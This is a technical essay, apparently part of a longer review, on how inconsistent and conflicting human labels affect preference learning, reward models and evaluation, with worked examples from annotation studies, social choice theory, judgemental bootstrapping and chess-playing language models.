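People who have real preferences can also fail the test. Someone who finds two answers almost equally good may choose one of them three times out of four, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this can be a real but weak preference. Participants in the kidney studies were also least consistent when the two patients were nearly equal by the participants' own standards. Dropping inconsistent answers would remove many of these close calls and make people in the dataset seem more certain than they are.

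But a near-tie between two answers doesn't explain why someone would score the same greeting 10 and then 100. Large swings on easy items are good evidence that something has gone wrong, while changes of mind on hard comparisons are weak evidence. Scoring repeated items consistently shows that a person is applying some standard, but we need another method to find out which one.

### Agreement on the verdict, disagreement over the reasons

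Asking for reasons is one such method, and it reveals disagreements that the labels don't show. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave two experts in human rights law the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the human rights convention that the applicant said a state had violated, the experts predicted the outcome and marked the words in the facts that supported their prediction. There were 76 pairs of case and article, and the experts' agreement on which words to mark was low, with an average kappa of 0.24.

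The experts had helped to write the guidelines, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of this disagreement. Missing information seems to have been the main cause. The experts agreed less about Article 6, the right to a fair trial, because it has many parts and the task did not say which was at issue. They also agreed less about secondary allegations that the court's database had left out. The average kappa was 0.15 or lower in each of these groups, compared with at least 0.26 for the remaining combinations. Agreement also tended to be lower when the statement of facts was longer.

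Xu and colleagues report, with some surprise, that the experts agreed more about which facts were relevant when they predicted different outcomes than when they predicted the same one. This would suggest that lawyers can rely on the same facts but weigh them differently. However, if the predictions were coded as their note describes, the result is the opposite, so it is safer not to draw conclusions from this finding.

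People can also keep a verdict but change their reason for it. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), five annotators judged whether statements followed from a text and then from an image, and explained each answer. The researchers examined 170 items on which the pattern of disagreement differed between text and image. Of the 391 pairs of explanations in which an annotator had kept the same label and the reasons could be compared, 157 (40%) showed a change of reason. The annotators had new evidence, so these changes were not capricious, but a dataset containing only labels would not record them.

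This matters for training because two judges who agree on one case for different reasons may disagree on the next. A model can also reach the right verdict for poor reasons. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a model to predict the human rights court's decisions and used two methods to extract the passages behind its predictions. In nine of ten cases with one method and seven of ten with the other, a legal expert found that the passages neither supported the outcome nor were enough to establish it. Many of the passages were fragments such as "stated that, based", so the fault may lie as much with the extraction methods as with the model.

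There is little point in recording who gave each reason if reasons differ only at random. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether they do, using four annotators who had judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. They converted each label and explanation into a list of numbers, removed much of what came from the sentences themselves, and trained a program to guess the annotator. The program was right 57% of the time from a single annotation (chance is 25%) and 96% of the time from the average of 50 annotations by the same person.

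So the annotators had stable habits, which showed clearly only over many cases. In their judgements, one annotator chose "neutral" more often than the others, and another chose "contradiction" more often. They also had habits of writing, and a program that used only surface features, such as the length of the explanation and the number of negations, identified the annotator 50% of the time. Chen and colleagues also trained language models to imitate particular annotators, with some success. But a stable pattern is not necessarily worth imitating, since an annotator can misread the task consistently.

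### Merge the labels, keep them all, or test them first

The traditional approach is to resolve disagreement into one label by majority vote or discussion. This makes most sense when a question has a right answer. Namazov and colleagues found that an earlier dataset labelled 3,549 training cases as ones where the human rights court had found no violation, but only 652 of those labels were correct. The court had declared most of the other cases inadmissible, so it had never decided whether there was a violation. Keeping such errors as an alternative point of view helps nobody. Discussion can also remove misunderstandings. Namazov and colleagues had four legal experts label 12 pilot cases in rounds, discussing their disagreements and revising the guidelines after each round.

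People can reach agreement by following a bad rule. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence in which the researchers used detailed definitions to get high agreement. The annotators did agree, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category of violence as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have accepted. Kraus and Kroll recommend resolving disagreement about observable facts, such as how often a name occurs in a document, and preserving it when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

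Supporters of "human label variation" want datasets to keep judges' differing labels. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, who also worked on the study of human rights lawyers, argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025; the German word means "an end in itself") that this variety has value in itself as an expression of human pluralism, even if it doesn't make models more accurate. They compare it to a court, which must issue one ruling but publishes the dissenting opinions. A practical argument for keeping the separate labels is that people can still calculate the majority from them, but couldn't recover them from the majority alone.

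This is a convincing case for storing every label, but a weaker one for training a model to reproduce the whole distribution of labels. Xu and colleagues want to keep only variation that isn't due to error, and admit that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. They cite Zhang and colleagues for the claim that errors account for less than a quarter of disagreements, but that figure refers to errors in the models' answers. A handful of labels is also a poor estimate of what a population thinks. If people are evenly split on a question, five annotators chosen at random will divide 4–1 or 5–0 about 38% of the time. The legal study had two experts per case, which is hardly enough to show a distribution.

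Ghafouri and colleagues would first test whether annotators have a preference to record, because they argue that no method of combining labels can recover an opinion nobody had. In their example, five annotators supply 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, for a total of $5,000, and a basic test that repeats 5% of the items adds only $250. Testing whether wording changes people's answers costs more, because somebody has to write pairs of items that are truly equivalent.

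If developers repeat items and exclude every annotator whose answers change, they may lose honest doubts about hard cases and keep confident misreadings. It would be better to use the repeated items to find which questions get unstable answers, and then ask the annotators why. Some will be able to point to a confusing instruction or a missing fact, which the developer can fix. But an expert with tacit knowledge may be unable to say whether she disagrees with a colleague because she values something different or because she has noticed something he missed.

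## What does a model learn from inconsistent labels?

A developer can train a model on conflicting labels without knowing why they conflict. If the conflicts come from random mistakes, the model can still learn the right pattern, but it needs more data. If they come from systematic mistakes, or from people wanting different things, more data won't help, and the model may rank two answers in the opposite order from most annotators.

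### Random mistakes

Suppose that attentive annotators would prefer the shorter of two answers 70% of the time, and that random slips then reverse 20% of the labels (the numbers are invented). The shorter answer's share falls to 62% (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), and its lead over an even split shrinks from 20 points to 12. If random slips reverse a share h of the labels, then

recorded lead = (1 − 2h) × true lead

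The lead keeps its direction as long as h is below a half, but a smaller lead is harder to distinguish from chance. Chance variation in a percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead 0.6 times as large takes about 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.6²).

| Labels reversed at random | Share of the true lead that remains | Labels needed, compared with clean data |
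|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |

These multiples are most accurate for small leads. In the example, where the true lead is fairly large, the developer would need about 3.1 times as many labels.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a similar result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. For a simplified kind of language model, their upper limit on the error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2h), so keeping the same guarantee takes 1/(1 − 2h)² times as much data. They also correct for the flips during training. Training minimises a penalty for predicting the labels badly, and they replace the usual penalty with this one:

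corrected penalty = [(1 − h) × penalty for the recorded label − h × penalty for the opposite label] / (1 − 2h)

With h at 0.2, this is 1.33 times the first penalty minus 0.33 times the second. Averaged over the random flips, it equals the penalty clean labels would have given. The developer has to know h, or try several values and see which works best.

Large networks can do worse than this arithmetic suggests, because they can memorise individual wrong labels as well as learn the general pattern. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a 10% increase in flipped preferences can cut a model's performance by 30%.

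### Systematic mistakes

Now suppose that 20% of the labels are wrong because annotators always misjudge one kind of case, such as confidently written medical answers. The error rate is the same as before, but a model can learn to predict these errors, and more data will reinforce them. Majority votes can also get less accurate with more annotators. If each annotator has a 40% chance of being right about a case, the majority of 11 annotators is right about 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2%.

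Xu and colleagues reversed some of the labels in a dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, using a rule that depended mostly on the length of the answers. They then trained a small language model and tested how often it preferred the right answer on clean data.

| Labels reversed by the rule | Standard DPO | DPO with Chowdhury and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
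| 20% | 83.5% | 87.8% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 73.7% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 56.8% |

With standard training, the model's error rate was close to the share of reversed labels, as we would expect if it had learned the reversals as part of the task. By the arithmetic above, random flips at 20% would have left the equivalent of about 15,300 clean comparisons, so they should have done much less harm. The correction for random flips helped when there were few reversals, but not at 30% or 40%.

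### The agreement ceiling

Inconsistent labels also limit how well a model can score on a test. Suppose that every case has a right answer, yes or no, and that each of two judges gives it with probability p. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If the judges agree 68% of the time, the square root is 0.6 and p, the chance that a judge is right, is 0.8, so a perfect model would match one judge's labels 80% of the time. This is the agreement ceiling, the highest score a perfect model could expect against inconsistent human labels. It is higher than 68% because two judges can disagree when either one is wrong, while a perfect model and a judge disagree only when the judge is wrong.

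Testing against majority labels raises the ceiling, because a majority of three such judges is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2) and a majority of five about 94%. On the same assumptions, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors implies a ceiling of about 84% against one contractor. The 53% agreement between researchers in TASTE, before they discussed their scores, implies a ceiling of about 62%.

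The result depends heavily on the formula's assumption that every case is equally hard. If 36% of cases were instead so clear that everyone got them right, and the rest so hard that judges were right only half the time, two judges would still agree 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5). But each judge would be right only 68% of the time, and so would a majority vote of three. If judges never do worse than chance on any case, an agreement rate of 68% is compatible with any ceiling from 68% to 80%.

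The formula also assumes that judges make their mistakes independently. If they shared all their mistakes, a model that made no mistakes would score worse than one that copied theirs. Even with independent mistakes, agreement alone can't show whether judges are right 80% of the time or 20% of the time, since both would produce 68% agreement.

If annotators' mistakes are random and new cases are cheap, a developer should label more training cases once each and keep repeated labels for the test set. Suppose the developer can afford 3,000 labels from annotators who are each right 80% of the time. Labelling 3,000 cases once each is worth about 1,080 clean labels (3,000 × 0.6²). Labelling 1,000 cases three times each and taking the majority label, which is wrong 10.4% of the time, is worth about 627.

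### Contested cases in medical tests

In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) study tests that treat the label most experts chose as the right answer. They assume that another expert will choose that label with a probability equal to the share of the original experts who chose it. If three of five radiologists see an enlarged heart, a sixth should agree with them 60% of the time. On 100 such X-rays, the sixth radiologist would have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching the majority on at least 80.

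Five radiologists labelled 500 chest X-rays for nine findings. Three other radiologists matched the majority label 95% of the time when the five had been unanimous, and 63% when they had split 3–2.

The gap between radiologists and models was also smaller on contested cases. When the five radiologists agreed about whether an X-ray showed a support device such as a pacemaker, the other radiologists matched them 98% of the time, while Google's Gemini 3 (no longer a current model) did so 72% of the time. When the five split 3–2, the figures were 67% and 62%. A test made up mostly of contested cases could therefore make a weak model look almost as good as an expert, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement.

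They go too far in suggesting that any classifier, human or machine, should be expected to score 60% where experts split 60–40. If 60% of all radiologists would say yes to an X-ray, a model that predicts yes will match the majority of five randomly chosen radiologists about 68% of the time. Another radiologist will match that majority only about 54% of the time. They also mention an earlier study in which models scored 67% on a task where people scored 57%, and attribute such results to chance. But a model that has learned to predict what most experts would say should beat a typical expert on this kind of test.

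### Pooling people who want different things

Every case so far has had a right answer, but annotators can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Suppose 51% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 49% rank them B, C, A. Most annotators prefer A to both B and C, yet a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons will give B the highest score.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Fitted score |
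|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% | 0 |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% | 0.71 |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% | −0.80 |

The last column shows the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores if annotators compare each pair equally often, with A's score set to zero. These scores imply that 33% of annotators prefer A to B, but the actual share is 51%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this happens in general. A reward model of this kind ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of people who prefer an answer to each of the others. The name comes from an 18th-century voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof, which goes roughly like this:

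1. Training adjusts the scores until no small change would make the recorded choices more probable.
2. At that point, each answer's average win rate according to the scores equals its average win rate in the data. If an answer won more often than its score implied, raising the score would improve the fit.
3. The higher an answer's score, the higher the average win rate it implies.
4. So the answer with the highest average win rate in the data gets the highest score.

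The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. Real reward models score all answers with one set of parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can give the lower score to an answer that every annotator prefers.

Putting B first may not be a mistake, since B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 49%. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) calls it counterintuitive that, in a similar example, the Borda count puts red first even though blue is the favourite colour of three people out of five. But someone choosing a colour for a shared room might well pick red, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues note the usual complaint that Borda can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

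More seriously, the result depends on which other answers are in the data. If the developer removes C, which everyone thinks is worse than B, A ranks above B. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-copies of one answer can change the scores of unrelated answers. One proposed remedy gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, but somebody has to decide when two answers count as close.

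Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for students from poor families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 units. Showing it brings an average gain of 3.2 units, but four in five users prefer the answer without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. But they also prove that if the variation in people's judgements is random and follows the same distribution for every answer, the reward model does rank answers by their average benefit.

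*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* argues that RLHF usually works fairly well even when users want different things. If the answers that annotators compare come from the same distribution as the model's own answers before RLHF, the result can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. Otherwise, the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A minority, such as the students who needed the grant, can still lose a lot when the average loss is small.

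Developers can avoid the Borda count by taking a majority vote on each pair before training. This amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of pairwise votes they win. In the example, A wins both its comparisons and comes first. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model trained this way gives the top score to any answer that beats every other by a majority. The paper adds that many datasets have only one label per pair, so the same result applies to ordinary RLHF and may explain why RLHF works well in practice.

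I don't expect this to help much when people disagree, because a single label records one person's view. In the example, a randomly chosen annotator would pick B over A 49% of the time. When the reward model learns from many similar pairs, each labelled by one person, it again averages over people. Majority labels instead hide the size of the split, since a 51% vote and a 99% vote produce the same label.

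### When the majority contradicts itself

Sometimes no answer beats all the others. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. No set of scores can represent this, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

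If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the reward model gives all three answers the same score. If the dataset leaves out the comparison of A with C, the best-fitting scores put A above B and B above C. These scores imply that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a similar cycle to show that what RLHF learns depends on which comparisons are in the data.

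*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that with at least three annotators, as the number of answers grows, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 and the probability that some answer beats all the others approaches 0. The proof assumes that people's rankings vary randomly and that every possible ranking has some chance of occurring. Real people agree that many answers are bad, so cycles among the good answers may be much rarer than the proof suggests.

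One way to handle a cycle without picking a single winner is Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce answers that people would prefer, on average, to those of any rival model. In the three-way cycle, the best strategy is to give each answer a third of the time. This treats the three groups equally, but the method doesn't protect minorities in general. In the earlier example, where A beats both alternatives with 51% of the vote, it would always choose A, and 49% of people would always get their last choice.

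A majority can also contradict itself on questions that are logically connected. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem, known as the discursive dilemma, in a 2002 paper. Suppose three reviewers agree that a proposal deserves funding only if it is both novel and sound:

| | Novel? | Sound? | Fund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
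| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every reviewer follows the rule, but the majority labels break it. A model trained on those labels would be given an example of a proposal labelled novel and sound but rejected, even though no reviewer chose that combination.

List and Pettit proved that no voting method, including majority voting, can guarantee consistent results if it accepts any consistent set of opinions, treats all judges alike, and decides each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. A developer who uses a rubric has to give up one of these conditions. Voting on the criteria and then applying the rule would fund this proposal, while voting only on the final decision would reject it. The individual reviewers' labels don't show which method is better.

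### Methods that look for one right answer

The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating the right answers and the judges' reliability at the same time, without an answer key. It works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the right answer for each case, such as the majority label.
2. Treating these guesses as correct, estimate how often each annotator gives each label when the right answer is yes, and when it is no.
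3. Use these rates to work out the probability of each answer for every case, giving more weight to reliable annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the first guesses, until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose one annotator who is right 90% of the time says yes, and two who are right 60% of the time say no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the first vote multiplies the odds of yes by 9 (0.9/0.1), and each of the others divides them by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). The final odds are 4 to 1, so the answer is probably yes, although the majority said no.

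This method assumes that each case has one right answer and that annotators make independent mistakes. It can fail badly when annotators disagree because they have different values. Suppose seven annotators always prefer a cautious answer and three always prefer a frank one. The method will score the seven as always right and the three as always wrong. It may then count a vote from one of the three as evidence for the opposite answer.

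*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to preference comparisons, with a tie as a third possible label. The method discards pairs whose most probable label is a tie, then gives each remaining pair more weight in training if the reliable annotators agree. With the setting used in the main comparison, the weight is about 0.88 for a unanimous pair and 0.51 for a 3–2 split between equally reliable annotators, so the split pair still gets more than half the weight of the unanimous one.

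They tested it on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the datasets in which Zhang and colleagues had studied the causes of disagreement. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on MultiPref. The percentages are how often an automatic judge preferred the Llama model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model on two sets of questions.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
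|---|---|---|
| DPO with equally weighted votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| The same, without the pairs annotators were least sure of | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weighting by agreement only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Estimated labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Estimated labels and weighting | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The improvement is modest and seems to come mainly from the estimated labels. Part of it may come from dropping contested pairs, since the share of ties on MultiPref rose from 12% to 29%. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list instead, which means "annotator 1" could be many different people. The method usually improved results there too. They take this as a sign that the positions capture real differences in how people labelled, but it could also mean that the method doesn't depend much on knowing who is reliable.

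A low reliability score does not necessarily mean that an annotator labels badly. *RE-PO* (2025), which uses a similar method, also found a group of MultiPref annotators with low scores and describes them as noisy. But Huang and colleagues found that most of the lowest scores in their own analysis belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs, so a developer who dismissed those annotators would be acting on too little data.

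Instead of asking which annotators are unreliable, Xu and colleagues ask which comparisons are likely to have the wrong label. Their method estimates a separate probability of reversal for each pair, using features such as the length of the answers. If the model thinks an annotator would truly prefer the recorded winner with probability p, and the chance of reversal is e, then

probability of the recorded label = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p)

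Training alternately improves the estimates of e and the language model. When e is above a half, the method can treat the recorded label as evidence for the opposite preference. In the experiment described earlier, the method scored between 98% and 99.6% at every level of reversal, while standard DPO fell to 58.6%.

This is an impressive result, but the test suited the method, because the reversals depended largely on length and the method used length to look for them. The method also assumes that people have one true preference, which the flipped labels misreport. If people really wanted something different from long answers than from short ones, the method might treat that preference as an error and reverse it. The test without artificial reversals, on another dataset called UltraFeedback, is closer to ordinary use. In that test, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 73.1%, but an automatic judge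 rated the model's answers no better.

### Methods that keep the disagreement

Soft labels are the simplest way to keep disagreement in the training data. If three of five annotators prefer A to B, the developer trains the model to predict a 60% preference for A instead of a definite win. This makes the model less prone to overconfidence about contested pairs. Soft labels don't require one right answer, but a reward model trained on them still gives each answer a single score. In the example with 51% and 49%, soft labels would reproduce the first table of percentages exactly, and B would still come first.

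Annotator-specific models predict what a particular person would say. They usually share most parameters across annotators and add a small part for each one, so that predictions for people with few labels can draw on everyone else's. If the annotators fall into two camps, the developer can then see this and decide how to respond, for example by giving each camp different answers. This requires more than one label from each person, because single comparisons can't distinguish indifference from a clash of strong preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some further assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is.

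These models allow the right answer to differ from person to person, but they rely on some stable pattern in each person's labels. They would learn little from the chatbot user who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100.

Distributional reward models can be trained without information about who gave each label. The simplest version Siththaranjan and colleagues describe gives each answer an average score and a spread. If A's average is one point above B's and both have a spread of 0.5, the model predicts that A will win about 92% of comparisons. If both have a spread of 2, it predicts about 64%. An ordinary reward model could predict 64% only by moving the scores closer together, whereas a distributional model can use a wide spread to represent an answer that some people love and others hate.

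Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on data from Anthropic in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The data used to train the reward models didn't include which instruction each annotator had followed. They then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time.

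One of the distributional models ranked the harmful answer higher 32% of the time when it used each answer's average score, but only 13% of the time when it used a score near the bottom of each answer's range. It chose the more helpful answer to harmless prompts 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Using the low score worked because harmful answers scored well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, which gave them a wide range of scores.

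Judging answers by their worst likely score makes sense when annotators object that an answer would help someone build a weapon, but less sense when some of them dislike jokes, because it gives the most critical annotators something close to a veto. The spread of scores doesn't show which kind of objection caused it, or whether the labels vary because people want different things or because the same people keep changing their minds.

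## Can a model judge better than the people it learned from?

A model can be more accurate than the people it learned from if many of their mistakes are random, because it learns the stable part of their judgement and leaves out much of the variation. Psychologists showed this around 1970 with simple formulas, and researchers have since reported similar results for language models that play chess or assess research ideas. It is less clear, however, that the models and the people had the same task in the studies of research ideas.

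### Replacing an expert with a formula

Judgemental bootstrapping means fitting a formula to an expert's own judgements and then using the formula in the expert's place. (Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for something unrelated.) It works as follows:

1. The expert judges a set of cases, each described by the same numerical cues, such as test scores.
2. An analyst finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to the expert's judgements.
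3. The formula judges new cases.

An analyst can fit a formula to a person's judgements without knowing the right answers. Suppose an admissions tutor's ratings fit the formula 0.6 × grades + 0.3 × test score, with both on the same scale. The formula will give two applicants with the same grades and test scores the same rating, even if the tutor would have marked one of them down at the end of a long day.

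*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from most neurotic to most psychotic, using only the 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed these patients, so Goldberg could check the ratings. On average, the psychologists' ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the formulas fitted to those ratings. The improvement was small, but 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist whose ratings they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

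Averaging worked better than modelling one person. The average rating of all 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random variation, so there was little left for the formula to remove. But averaging requires all 29 psychologists to judge every new patient, while a formula takes almost no effort to use. A formula fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46, so there is less reason to model the expert when the right answers are available.

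### The lens model equation

The lens model equation shows when a formula will beat the expert. It takes its name from Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which people see the world through a set of imperfect cues. An analyst fits two formulas to the same cues, one to predict the right answers and one to predict the expert's judgements. Then

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

| Term | What it measures |
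|---|---|
| r | The correlation between the expert's judgements and the right answers |
| Rₑ | How well the first formula predicts the right answers |
| Rₛ | How well the second formula predicts the expert's judgements |
| G | The correlation between the two formulas' predictions, which is high if the expert weights the cues roughly correctly |
| C | The correlation between what the two formulas miss |

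The first half of the equation is the accuracy the expert gets from weighing the cues. The second half is the accuracy from anything else, such as noticing an unrecorded cue or seeing that two cues matter only in combination. The formula fitted to the expert has an accuracy of G × Rₑ. It applies the expert's weights consistently but loses whatever C contributes.

Suppose G is 0.8, Rₑ is 0.8 and Rₛ is 0.7. The formula's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If C is 0, the expert's accuracy is 0.64 × 0.7 = 0.448, so the formula is much more accurate. If C is 0.5, the expert gains another 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.714 = 0.214 and reaches 0.662, slightly more accurate than the formula. The two are equally accurate when C is about 0.45.

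Using both would be better still. With C at 0.5, the expert's departures from the formula correlate at 0.3 with the right answers (0.5 × 0.6). The best weighted combination of the formula's predictions and these departures would reach a correlation of √(0.64² + 0.3²), or about 0.71. The expert alone does worse because she gives her departures too much weight. So an expert's intuition is worth keeping whenever C is above zero, even if the expert is less accurate than the formula. But the analyst needs some right answers to estimate C and decide how much weight to give the intuition.

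Goldberg's psychologists averaged 0.68 for G, 0.46 for Rₑ, 0.77 for Rₛ and 0.08 for C. Applying their weights imperfectly lowered their accuracy by about 0.07 (0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23), and their intuition added back about 0.05.

Psychologists often call Rₛ "consistency", which can be misleading. An expert who combines the cues in a complicated way will have a low Rₛ even if she would give exactly the same answers next month. Asking her to judge the same cases twice helps to distinguish complicated judgement from inconsistency. If Rₛ is 0.7, the formula accounts for 49% of the variation in her judgements (0.7²). If her two sets of judgements have a correlation of only 0.49, the rest of the variation is occasion noise, and the formula is no worse for leaving it out. If the correlation is 0.9, another 41% of the variation is stable but not captured by the formula. That part could be tacit skill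 or a personal quirk, and the only way to tell is to compare her judgements with the right answers.

### How much of the expert is in the formula?

The largest review of this research is *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), whose working-paper version covers 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. People's judgements had an average correlation of 0.55 with the right answers, compared with 0.64 for formulas fitted to those judgements.

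C averaged only 0.05, but this may understate the role of intuition, because many experimental papers gave no value for C and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero. C was also higher in tasks where people had to find or assess the cues themselves (0.13) than in tasks where the experimenter supplied them (0.03). Karelaia and Hogarth take this as a sign that people were using information the researchers had not recorded. An experiment that gives experts only a row of numbers may therefore miss much of what they can do.

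Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, reviewed 35 studies of more realistic tasks and also found that the formulas usually did better than the judges. They found no clear evidence that the result depended on whether the judges were experts or novices. But life insurance managers outperformed their formulas by 0.08 at predicting which salesmen would succeed, and clinicians who estimated IQ from inkblot tests outperformed theirs by 0.14 or more.

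Robyn Dawes argued that the formulas don't succeed by capturing the expert's tacit sense of how much each cue matters. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he compared these formulas with ones whose weights he and Bernard Corrigan had chosen at random. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that good grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. The table gives average correlations with the right answers.

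| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
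| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did at least as well as the judges' own weights in three of the five tasks and almost as well in a fourth. Equal weights did better than the judges' weights in all five. Some of these figures are weak evidence; the admissions committee's 0.19, for instance, comes from only 23 students, all of whom the committee had admitted. But the pattern makes it hard to believe that the experts' weights were valuable. The formulas mostly needed a list of relevant cues and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and an expert can usually state both.

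Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining the information. In a study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features, and rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival. The formula still depended on the doctors' skill in seeing those features, which is the sort of skill Polanyi's radiology students learned.

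The comparison can also depend on how the analyst prepares the cues. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 loan officers used financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 72% for the formulas fitted to their judgements. Goldberg then adjusted the ratios for their very uneven distributions and refitted the formulas, and 72% of the new formulas beat the officers they were based on. Dawes points out that using only the ratio of assets to liabilities gave the right prediction 80% of the time.

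### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

A language model that learns by imitation can do better than the people it imitates. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed this with small language models trained to predict the next move in written records of online chess games. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, and two others had limits of 1300 and 1500. The training data included the result of each game, but not the players' ratings or which moves were good. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500, well above anyone whose games they had learned from. The third model did not beat its limit.

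The improvement depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses among its options. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as it predicts a player would. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move. In an invented example, 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the other 60% split evenly among six blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move about 40% of the time. Near 0, it plays it almost every time, because each blunder attracts only 10% of players.

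Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit majority vote. They prove that if all the experts contribute equally to the data, a model that imitates them perfectly at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best of them, because it only reproduces their average. At a low temperature, the model can beat the best expert if the experts are good at different things. It can also beat a single expert whose mistakes are random, which is close to what Goldberg's formulas did.

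Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This pattern makes sense if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders.

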